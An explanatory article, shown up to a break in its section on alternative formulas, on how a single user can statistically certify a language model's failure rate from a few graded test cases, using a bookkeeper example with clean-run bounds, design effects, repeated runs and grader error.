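# Certifying a language model's reliability for one user from a few test cases

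## What a reliability certificate for one user says

A large language model is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. The companies that make these models describe their quality with benchmark scores, which give the share of a fixed public set of test questions that a model answers correctly. But customers use models for different tasks, such as drafting letters or writing computer code, and someone who wants to hand real work to a model needs to know how often it will go wrong on the requests they will send. A reliability certificate for one user uses outputs that the user has graded to put an upper limit on that error rate, with a stated degree of confidence. Factories have long used the same statistics to accept or reject batches of goods, and engineers use them to test safety-critical software. The single-user case is harder because there is little data, since one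 person can grade perhaps ten to a hundred outputs.

### The terms, on one example

In a hypothetical example, a self-employed bookkeeper has a log of 600 questions from her clients, such as when a tax payment falls due, whether a laptop counts as an expense, or why an invoice does not match a bank entry. She wants a language model to draft the replies. She has time to grade about 30 drafts and will accept up to one bad draft in ten. Before she relies on the model, she wants 95% confidence that it meets that standard.

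Her *task distribution* is the mix of tasks that she brings to the model, with their frequencies. Software engineers call it the operational profile. A *failure* is an output that does not do what she requires, and she has to settle what that means before she starts: a wrong tax rate surely counts, a stiff tone perhaps not. A *case* is one task from her distribution whose output she has graded as a success or a failure. The *failure rate* is the probability that the model fails on the next task drawn from her distribution. In symbols,

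$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x),$$

where *P(x)* is the share of task *x* in her work and *f(x)* is the probability that the model fails on it. For an ordinary deterministic program *f(x)* is either 0 or 1. A language model can answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so *f(x)* may lie anywhere between.

The bookkeeper can't observe *p* directly, so she uses graded cases to compute an *upper bound*, which lies above the true failure rate with a stated confidence. The *confidence level*, here 95%, is the minimum share of repeated tests in which a bound computed this way would lie above the true rate. She compares the bound with her *tolerance*, the highest failure rate she will accept, which she set at 10% before testing. If the bound is at or below the tolerance, she has a *certificate*. It holds for her, for this type of task, at this confidence level and for one *configuration*,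 meaning the model version together with its standing instructions, settings, tools and the documents it can look up. A *false pass* is a certificate granted when the true failure rate exceeds the tolerance. At 95% confidence, a model that is too unreliable for her gets a certificate in at most one test in twenty.

The decision to accept a service depends on the upper bound on its failure rate rather than the observed rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a made-up customer-support example in which the operator will accept a service only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures per billing conversation is below 2.5%. The test yields an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the operator must decline even though the estimate is below the limit. The test does not establish whether the true failure rate is above or below 2.5%.

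### Ten good replies

Suppose the bookkeeper grades ten drafts and finds nothing wrong with any of them. At 95% confidence, she can then rule out only failure rates above about 26%. A model that fails on 10% of her tasks would still get through all ten without a failure with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and one that fails on 20% would do so with probability 11%. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%, found by solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 25.9%. To show at the same confidence that the failure rate is within her tolerance of 10%, she would need a clean run (a test without a single failure) nearly three times as long.

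The error bar that most people learn first fails at a perfect score. For an observed success share *θ̂* in *N* cases, it is ±1.96 times the square root of *θ̂*(1 − *θ̂*)/*N*, which is zero when *θ̂* is 1, so ten out of ten is reported as 100% with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this problem in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and also test the formula more generally. They simulated 200 data sets for each of 100 values of a model's true accuracy, at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and measured the intervals' *coverage*, the share that contained the true value. Coverage was well below the nominal level on small samples, and even at 100 questions the "95%" intervals had a coverage of 92.5%. Better formulas for small samples exist and are no harder to use.

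"95%" can mean two different things. A confidence statement describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 25.9%, fewer than one test in twenty would produce ten clean drafts. This does not give the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 25.9%, or below any other value. A Bayesian statement does, but it requires a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test. If the bookkeeper starts out regarding every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, ten clean drafts give her a 69% probability that the rate is at most 10%. If she starts with a more favourable prior whose average failure rate is 10%, a Beta(1, 9) distribution, the same ten drafts give her 86%. Bowyer and colleagues remark that people commonly read confidence statements as if they were Bayesian ones. The Bayesian statement is usually what people want,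 but its value depends on where the prior came from, and results from other users are the obvious source.

### Why a benchmark score does not settle it

A benchmark can supply thousands of test cases, but they don't come from the user's own work. Zhao draws on the tradition of software reliability to separate testing that looks for faults from testing that supports a decision to accept. Many benchmarks are closer to a driving lesson, in which the learner repeats difficult manoeuvres, than to a driving test, which follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. Their designers pick hard questions to expose weaknesses, but the number of weaknesses is a poor guide to how often anyone will run into them. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a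 hundred of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Zhao concludes from this that reliability is a property of a model in the hands of particular users. The reasons follow from the formula for *p*. Two people who send different tasks have different weights *P(x)*, and two who send the same tasks but require different things have different failure probabilities *f(x)*, because one rejects a draft that the other accepts. Wording also matters. In work that Zhao cites, changing the prompt format without changing the meaning moved the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. Zhao presents all this as a research agenda, and the proposed method as a whole has not yet been validated. We hardly need an experiment to know that changing the mix of tasks can change the failure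 rate of a model that is not equally reliable on everything, but we do need evidence of how large the effect is.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, supply an illustration. (Zhao is among the co-authors, so this is not independent support.) They ran several models on two sets of reading questions: BoolQ, which asks for a yes or no about a short passage, and RACE-H, multiple-choice comprehension at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. The researchers then varied the share of RACE-H questions in an imagined user's work and recomputed the reliability that their statistical model inferred. For GPT-4o it moved a great deal and for Sonnet 4.5 only a little. Weighting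 the raw scores by hand gives a fair idea of the sizes:

| Share of RACE-H questions in the user's work | Failure rate, GPT-4o | Failure rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 10.6% |
| 51.7% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 41.2% | 15.4% |

A user who asks only yes-or-no questions would even see slightly fewer failures from GPT-4o than from the other model (9.1% against 10.0%). The task mixes are assumptions, since nobody measured what real users ask. The 55.2% score also looks odd, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions and the paper's description of its plots ranks the models on RACE-H in a different order from its table of scores. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to GPT-4o, let alone newer models, but the mechanism only requires that a model do better on some tasks than on others.

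Current models are also uneven, though less dramatically. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who chose the overall leader would therefore get the model that scored lower on software engineering, although the gaps are small and index points are not failure rates.

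### What people prefer and what fails

Most of the evidence on how much real users differ from one another comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a request to two models and vote for the better answer. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took an early public data set from the site and kept the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the one from everybody's votes. They did this once with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts the ratings after every vote, and once with the Bradley-Terry model, which fits one strength per model to all the votes at once. A correlation of 1 means that a user's ranking agrees perfectly with the general one, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry.

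The paper presents this as a dramatic divergence of tastes. That interpretation seems too strong, because a few dozen votes spread over as many as 20 models yield a very noisy ranking, and noise alone pulls such a correlation towards zero even for a user with entirely average taste.

The same votes give 0.43 by one method and 0.04 by the other, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method. Some of the divergence is probably real, because Gârbacea and colleagues could partly predict a user's ratings from the topics and style of their requests, which would not be possible if the divergence were pure noise. But they tested their predictor on only 18 users, the same 18 they used to tune it.

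Larger groups give steadier estimates. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compares the global ranking with 388 rankings for subgroups of Arena voters. Rankings by language predicted votes within a group better than the global ranking did, but rankings by type of task did not. These data usually include too few votes per person to rank models for a single user. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites an Arena data set of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

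Many people therefore try models out for themselves. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied this habit, known as vibe-testing, in *From Feelings to Metrics*. They used 40 public comparison reports and a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people who use AI daily. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models informally, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked what they look for, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their way of working.

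The researchers also simulated the practice with language models. One model rewrote programming problems to suit four imagined users, from beginner to advanced developer, and others compared the answers from each user's point of view. A correct program beat an incorrect one, and the judges' preferences decided the remaining comparisons. For the beginner, GPT-5.1 won 3% of its comparisons with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems of one benchmark and 77% on the personalised versions. With neutral rewording, it won 6%. But the personalised rewriting changed length, context and constraints together, and a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the personalised problems, so part of the change may come from the judges' own biases.

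The larger limitation of all these studies for the bookkeeper is that they mostly measure preference. She may prefer one draft to another when both are good enough to send, or when both contain the same wrong tax rate. A ranking of models doesn't include a failure rate, and informal testing seldom produces one either, because people try the tasks that interest them and don't keep count.

Epoch AI's tests on its own office work come closer to her question. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models by the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected any of their outputs or sent it back for revision if a human had submitted it. Hong's (2026) follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models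 met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. Epoch had dropped one simpler task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first try "most of the time", a frequency that a certificate would give as a number.

The company that provides the bookkeeper's model also holds graded results for 200 other bookkeepers. Results from other users or from public tests are called *population data*, and letting them influence the conclusion about her is called *borrowing*. Borrowing could help because she can grade only 30 drafts herself, and the other bookkeepers' clients presumably ask much the same questions as hers. But some of her clients may work in the one trade with unusual tax rules, and then the model could be reliable for the other 200 bookkeepers and still be unreliable for her.

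## Stating the claim and drawing the test cases

The bookkeeper's own 30 drafts are the only direct evidence about her clients, however useful the results from the other 200 bookkeepers are. What her drafts can show depends on what she claims, which questions she tests and what she counts as a failure, all of which she decides before grading the first draft. Statistical methods can correct some mistakes made at this stage, such as counting near-duplicates as separate cases, but they can't correct for leaving difficult clients out of the sample.

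### Writing the claim down

Zhao's customer-support example is also a template for the claim. The imagined service reads account summaries and policy documents, answers billing questions and can recommend that a human take over, but it can't change an account. The operator's acceptance expires on a set review date, or earlier if the service, its users or the grading rules change materially. The bookkeeper has to decide the same things, though her answers are simpler.

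| Decision | Zhao's billing service | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tasks | Customers with a stated mix of requests | Her clients, with the mix in her log of 600 questions |
| Unit | One conversation about a billing dispute | One draft reply to one question |
| Failure | Materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account data, or a false report that the dispute is resolved | A draft with a wrong or missing fact, figure or deadline |
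| Refusals and loose ends | A written rule for escalation, abandonment and conversations that reach the turn limit | A refusal counts as a failure |
| Configuration | Model, standing instructions, settings, retrieval, filters, permissions and routing | Model version, her instructions, default settings and her tax tables |
| Requirement | 95% upper bound below 2.5% | 95% upper bound of at most 10% |

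The choice of unit can greatly change the measured failure rate. If 5% of single replies fail, independently of one another, 18.5% of four-reply conversations contain at least one failure (1 − 0.95⁴). The bookkeeper's clients mostly want a single answer, so she grades single drafts and starts a fresh session for each so that nothing carries over from the previous question. Someone who develops a contract with the model over ten turns should grade the whole conversation, and must decide beforehand when a conversation ends and how to count an abandoned one.

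The failure rule should fit into a sentence or two, with borderline examples on both sides. For example, a draft with the right deadline but a clumsy opening passes, while one that explains the right rule but uses last year's rate fails. She also fails a correct answer that leaves out the form the client must file. She has to decide that now, because she will be tempted to decide it differently at draft 27. By Zhao's criterion, a specification is good if independent assessors would construct the same units from it and interpret the outcomes in the same way. She can check this by having a colleague grade five old replies separately from her. Where failures differ greatly in seriousness, she needs separate claims, perhaps 10% for drafts that need correcting and far less for drafts that reveal one client's affairs to another.

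Automatic scoring rules need the same care. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small open models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but the scoring program still read only the first character of each output. Average accuracy was 14%, against about 80% with other prompts. When they rescored the same outputs with a program that looked for the final answer, accuracy was 76%, so the scoring rule caused nearly all of the drop.

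Whether a refusal counts as a failure has to be decided separately, and the answer depends on the service. Zhao points to experiments with older models in which the versions trained to follow instructions were more often correct, but also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. For the billing operator, passing a customer to a human may be the right response. The bookkeeper wants drafts, so she counts a refusal as a failure. A colleague who mainly fears wrong advice could count it as a success and report the share of refusals separately. Neither should drop refusals from the count, because a model that declined every hard question would then appear very reliable.

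She also fixes the tolerance and the confidence level before she sees any results. If she finds two failures and then raises the tolerance to 20%, the 95% confidence level no longer describes the procedure she followed.

She must test the configuration she will use, so she can't lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, just to get steadier scores. The practice is common, but Miller (2024) advises against it in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In one of the paper's examples, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, but the higher score doesn't apply to someone who uses the normal setting. She records the date, the model version and her instructions, since a later change to the model or the instructions can invalidate the certificate.

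### Drawing from the log

Each kind of request should be as likely to appear in the test as in the bookkeeper's work. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state this requirement for safety-critical software, where engineers generate random test inputs with the frequencies of real operation. The bookkeeper can easily meet it with her log. She numbers the questions from 1 to 600, has a spreadsheet pick 30 numbers at random, and sends the model those questions in the clients' own words, including the dull and badly spelled ones. She draws the numbers before she sees any output, and she keeps every question drawn, even if it looks unfair or would take long to grade. If the log contains entries that ask for nothing, such as thank-you notes, she removes them by a rule she wrote before the draw.

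Picking test cases by hand can make a false pass much more likely. Suppose that 80% of her questions are routine and the model fails on 5% of them, while the other 20% involve unusual tax rules and it fails on 45% of those. Its overall failure rate is 13%, which is above her tolerance, so it should not pass. If she tests it on 30 of her questions drawn at random, it has a 1.5% chance of passing with no failures. If she writes 30 textbook questions instead, all of them routine, that chance rises to 21%.

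Memorable cases tend to overstate the failure rate instead, because people remember the awkward ones. A sample in which half the questions involved unusual rules would show a failure rate of about 25%. The 30 most recent questions might all come from the week before one filing deadline. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are no substitute either, because users record feedback selectively, as Zhao notes.

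A user without a log can start one by saving every request. Two or three weeks may be enough, and old e-mails or support tickets can sometimes serve as a log immediately. The log should include requests the user handled without the model if the model will take those over too.

A user with no time for any of this can list the types of task, guess how often each occurs, and find a few real examples of every type. The result depends on the guesses, and Zhao suggests using a range of plausible mixes when nobody can defend exact frequencies. In the example above, if unusual questions could make up anywhere from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall failure rate lies between 9% and 17%, and the bookkeeper can't tell whether the model meets her standard even if she knows the exact failure rate for each type of question. Reweighting also doesn't help with a type of task that has no test cases.

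### Cases that fail together

Random drawing from the whole log also deals with a less obvious problem. Suppose the bookkeeper opens the folders of ten clients instead and takes three questions from each. One client runs a business with odd tax rules, and if the model gets the first of that client's questions wrong, it will probably get the other two wrong as well. The 30 cases then carry less information than 30 separate ones. The usual correction divides their number by the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics:

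$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, *m* the number per client, and *ρ* the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same client. The result is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases carrying the same information. With three cases per client and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so 30 cases count as about 19. By the same reasoning as for ten drafts, a clean run of 30 independent cases puts the upper bound at 9.5%. With 19 the bound is near 15%, so a certificate that looked valid with 30 is invalid. If each client's questions always succeeded or failed together (ρ = 1), she would have the equivalent of ten independent cases and a bound of 25.9%.

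The formula is derived from variances and is only approximate for a clean run. If the clients' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, an exact calculation gives 12.7%, still above her tolerance.

She can't estimate ρ from a clean run, since there are no failures to compare, so she has to assume a value. Miller's figures for Anthropic models on three public test sets give some idea of realistic values. Allowing for the grouping of questions multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on RACE-H, 1.88 on MGSM (the same school mathematics problems in several languages) and 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. These factors correspond to correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 under the design effect formula.

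When she draws at random from all 600 questions, two of the sampled questions may still come from the same client. The ordinary formula holds for the mix of questions in the log, because each draw from that mix is independent. But it doesn't cover work that the log doesn't represent. If the 600 questions all come from one spring, or if one large client sent half of them and then leaves, her future work may look different.

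Test questions that people compose tend to resemble one another. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how similar the questions were within each of 15 public test sets and subsets, and found more clustering in all 15 than chance would produce. On four collections of prompts designed to make a model misbehave, the usual practice of counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 30 cases would be equivalent to between 5 and 23 independent ones. These collections are an extreme example, since their makers often write many variations on one known weakness, but a user who writes 30 test questions in an afternoon will probably repeat some ideas too.

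Correcting for the grouping afterwards is hard with so few cases. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that on small samples the intervals contained the true value less often than they should, even with the standard correction for groups. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with the groups built into it gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

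Salako and Zhao consider a harder case, in which the assessor only suspects that the tests are correlated. They describe the software with two unknowns: *x*, the probability that a run fails, and *λ*, the probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. The runs are independent if *λ* equals *x*, and failures come in bursts if *λ* is larger. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the two unknowns, for example 75% confidence that *x* is at most 1 in 100,000 and some probability that failures come in bursts. Salako and Zhao then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

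In their example, confidence that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, but eventually falls. After a long enough run without failures, other explanations become more likely, such as that the test cases were all easy or that the checking missed the failures. A few isolated failures can even leave the assessor more confident than none would, because they are evidence against the tests all succeeding or failing together. For simple software that may have no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. With a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 10% probability of positive correlation, it never exceeds 87.5%.

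Nobody would give a language model much chance of being perfect, so the first pattern is the relevant one. However, these examples involve far lower failure rates and far longer tests than the bookkeeper's. With 30 cases, the formula matters less to her than the two pessimistic explanations, and she can check both.

### New questions or repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but repeated runs of one question can add much less information than the same number of new questions. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem had a median of 0.74, which gives five runs a design effect of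 about 4. If the bookkeeper's questions behaved similarly and she spent her 30 gradings on six questions with five drafts each, she would have the equivalent of seven or eight independent cases. Even if all 30 drafts passed, she could bound the failure rate only near 33%.

The reason is visible in the variance of an average score over *n* questions with *K* runs each, which Miller splits into two parts:

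$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

The first part comes from which questions happen to be in the sample, the second from the model's own inconsistency. Running each question more times shrinks only the second part, while adding questions shrinks both. Repeats therefore help more when the model is more inconsistent. In Miller's illustration, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited repeats would remove two thirds of the variance. Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller benefit on the real programming problems, where unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most inconsistent one. They ran the models at a low temperature, and repeats would help more at a higher one.

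*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reached a similar conclusion on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Running each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls on new questions first, then on new wordings once the questions ran out. The bookkeeper has 600 questions and can grade 30, so she won't run out of new ones.

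Repeating a question can still be useful. Working out the correct answer to a tax question may take her ten minutes, and comparing a second draft with it only one. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per question from the ratio of the first time to the second. With the variances they measured, the best number is about 0.53 times the square root of that ratio, which for a ratio of ten is between one and two runs. She might therefore grade a second draft for some questions, as long as she counts questions rather than drafts when she computes the bound. With two or three runs, she can also see whether the model fails a question consistently or only sometimes, and so whether asking again would help.

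A much larger budget can shift the balance between new tasks and repeats further. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits 1,100 outputs between them and uses the agreement between repeats to narrow the interval. On a programming benchmark, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 31%.

Some failures affect a whole run at once. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each model three times. Several made no errors in the runs they completed but failed outright in another. If the bookkeeper produces all 30 drafts in one batch, a fault of this kind will spoil all of them or none, and she will learn almost nothing about how often it happens. She would learn more by spreading the drafts over several days, which takes no extra work.

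Rewording a question is a milder form of repetition. The effect of wording on accuracy varies widely between models and tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared four ways of asking small models to judge whether a film review was positive. Accuracy varied by 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and by 50 for Mistral-7B, a model nearly twice its size. On MMLU, by contrast, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. The bookkeeper doesn't need to know how sensitive her model is to wording if she uses her clients' own words, because a random draw from the log will include their phrasings in roughly the right proportions. Invented paraphrases would add wordings that her clients may never use. If she plans to rewrite each question into a fixed template before sending it, the template is part of the configuration, so she should test with it.

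### The user as an imperfect grader

So far we have assumed that the user's grades are correct, but her standard can shift while she grades, and she can overlook failures.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) documents the first problem, which it calls *criteria drift*. Nine practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts and lay users, who became more inclined to add criteria about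 formatting and readability after seeing outputs. That study does not settle whether people were discovering what they really wanted or reacting to the particular outputs they saw.

The second possibility is a danger for a certificate, because loosening the rule to fit the model's habits lowers the measured failure rate without improving the drafts. One of the nine practitioners suggested that the tool make everyone look at 20 examples first. The bookkeeper can do this with drafts for questions outside her sample, revising her rule as often as she likes before she freezes it. If she still has to change it during the test, she regrades all the drafts, starting with the first.

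Even with a fixed scale, people may rate the same thing differently at different times. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them they would see it again. The agreement between the two ratings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings varied so much that a change of less than 4.4 points out of 10 could be noise. A tax deadline is much easier to judge than a research idea, so her grades should be steadier. She can check by mixing five early drafts back into the pile and grading them again.

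The second problem biases the result in the model's favour. The experiments on avoided questions that Zhao cites come from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). By Zhao's account, their human participants overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) adds that fluent wording and citations can hide factual errors from human evaluators. Professionals miss some errors too. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

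If she knows what share of failures she misses, she can correct for it. Suppose she overlooks 30% of them. The rate of failures she notices is then 0.7 times the true rate, so she has to divide her upper bound by 0.7. The 9.5% bound from 30 clean drafts becomes 13.6%, which is above the 10% limit, so she has no certificate. To get below 10%, she would need a bound below 7% on the rate of failures she notices, which takes 42 clean drafts. Failing a good draft by mistake only makes the bound more cautious.

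Her own miss rate is harder to measure. A colleague could plant ten drafts with realistic errors among the others. If she caught seven, her best estimate of her miss rate would be the 30% above, but with so few planted drafts the 95% lower limit on her catch rate is 39%. Dividing 9.5% by 0.39 gives a bound of 24%, and the combined confidence is only 90% because each of the two limits can fail 5% of the time. With so few cases, reducing the misses works better than correcting for them. She can miss fewer errors by writing down the correct answer, and everything a complete reply must contain, before she opens the draft.

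## How many cases are needed when only the user's own results count

If the bookkeeper draws her questions at random and grades the drafts correctly, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. She can therefore calculate before the test how many drafts she needs to grade. The calculations below assume that the cases are independent.

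### The clean run

A model with failure rate *p* gets through *n* cases without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Let *τ* be the tolerance and *α* the accepted risk of a false pass, which is 5% at 95% confidence. The test is strict enough if a model that fails at exactly the tolerance passes with probability at most *α*:

$$(1-\tau)^n \le \alpha$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *τ*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of cases:

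$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\tau)}$$

For a tolerance of 10%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.1054, or 28.4, so the bookkeeper needs 29 clean drafts. A model worse than the tolerance passes even less often, so the 5% limit holds for every model that ought to fail. She would need 22 clean drafts for 90% confidence and 44 for 99%.

For small tolerances, −ln(1 − *τ*) is close to *τ*, and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so *n* is about 3/*τ*, which is easy to work out in one's head. Equivalently, *n* clean cases put the upper bound at about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule gives 10% for 30 clean drafts (the exact figure is 9.5%) and 30% for ten (the exact figure is 25.9%). It always errs on the side of caution by overestimating the bound.

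### When some drafts fail

The same reasoning works for any number of failures. If *k* of *n* drafts fail, the upper bound *p*ᵤ is the failure rate at which a result this good or better would have a probability of only *α*:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=\alpha$$

With *k* = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is the one for a clean run. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and statisticians usually call it exact because its error rate never exceeds *α*, whatever the true failure rate is. The proof relies on the bound rising with the number of failures observed. For a given true failure rate, let *m* be the largest number of failures whose bound is below that rate. The bound is wrong only if the test produces *m* failures or fewer. A model whose true failure rate equals the bound for *m* would produce that few with probability *α*. The actual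 model has a higher failure rate, so its probability of doing so is lower.

The equation has no simple solution once there are failures, but Excel can solve it with the formula BETA.INV(0.95, *k*+1, *n*−*k*). For 30 drafts, the upper bound is 9.5% after no failures, 14.9% after one, 19.5% after two and 23.9% after three. The bookkeeper tolerates a failure rate of 10%, so even one failure in 30 rules out certification. With three failures, the observed rate is exactly 10%, but the upper bound is more than twice that.

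If she wants to allow for failures, she has to grade more drafts. The table gives the smallest number of cases that supports a certificate at 95% confidence.

| Tolerance | No failure allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Someone who can grade a hundred outputs can certify a tolerance of 5% if at most one fails, or 10% if at most four fail (which takes 89 cases). They can't certify a tolerance of 1%, however well the model does. This matters for serious failures, such as revealing one client's affairs to another, where the bookkeeper would want a tolerance far below 1%. With her 30 drafts, she can catch a model that does this often, but she can't confirm that a model does it only rarely.

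Most statistical packages return a two-sided 95% interval by default, with a 2.5% chance of error on each side. After 30 clean drafts, the upper end of that interval is 11.6%, so the bookkeeper would refuse a model that had met her standard if she relied on it. To get the one-sided 95% bound, she can request a 90% interval and use only its upper end.

### The chance that a good model passes

The calculation so far limits only her risk of accepting a bad model. She can also reject a good one, and with few cases this happens often. A model that fails on 2% of her tasks has a fifth of the failure rate she allows, but its probability of getting through 29 drafts without a failure is only 0.98²⁹, or 56%. She would therefore reject it 44% of the time.

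This risk depends almost entirely on the ratio of the model's failure rate to the tolerance. A clean-run test has just enough cases to make (1 − *τ*)ⁿ about 5%, so for small rates a model with failure rate *p* passes with a probability of about 0.05 to the power *p*/*τ*. That probability is 22% if the model's failure rate is half the tolerance, 55% if it is a fifth and 74% if it is a tenth. A stricter tolerance requires more cases but barely changes these percentages.

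Allowing some failures gives good models a better chance. All four plans in the next table are for a tolerance of 10%.

| True failure rate | 29 cases, no failure | 46 cases, at most 1 | 61 cases, at most 2 | 89 cases, at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2% | 56% | 77% | 88% | 97% |
| 5% | 23% | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The last row hardly changes because every plan limits the false-pass risk to 5%. The additional drafts give the models in the rows above a better chance of passing, especially those that fail about 1% or 2% of the time. Even 89 cases are too few to give a model that fails on 5% of tasks an 80% chance of passing. The bookkeeper would need about 180.

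The better plan for her depends on what she already suspects about the model. If she has used it for months and rarely seen a bad draft, a clean run of 29 cases may be enough. If she has seen an occasional mistake, the clean-run test will probably fail, and she would do better to find time for 46 drafts or not start. With her present limit of about 30 drafts, she can use only the clean-run plan. She should then stop at 29, because the certificate doesn't require a thirtieth draft, and checking one would give a good model another chance to fail.

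She can save some work by stopping as soon as the model fails, which happens at the first bad draft in the 29-case plan and at the second in the 46-case plan. This can't add false passes, because she stops early only when the model has already failed.

### Other formulas, fewer cases

Two recent studies of language-model testing recommend other formulas than the exact one, and these formulas appear to require fewer cases. The best known is the Wilson interval of 1927. The textbook error bar takes its standard error from the observed failure share. Wilson computed the standard error from each candidate value of the true rate instead, and kept every value within *z* standard errors of the observed share. For *k* failures in *n* cases the upper end is

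$$\frac{k+\frac{z^2}{2}+z\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}}{n+z^2}$$

where *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound. After a clean run this reduces to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 2.71/(*n* + 2.71).

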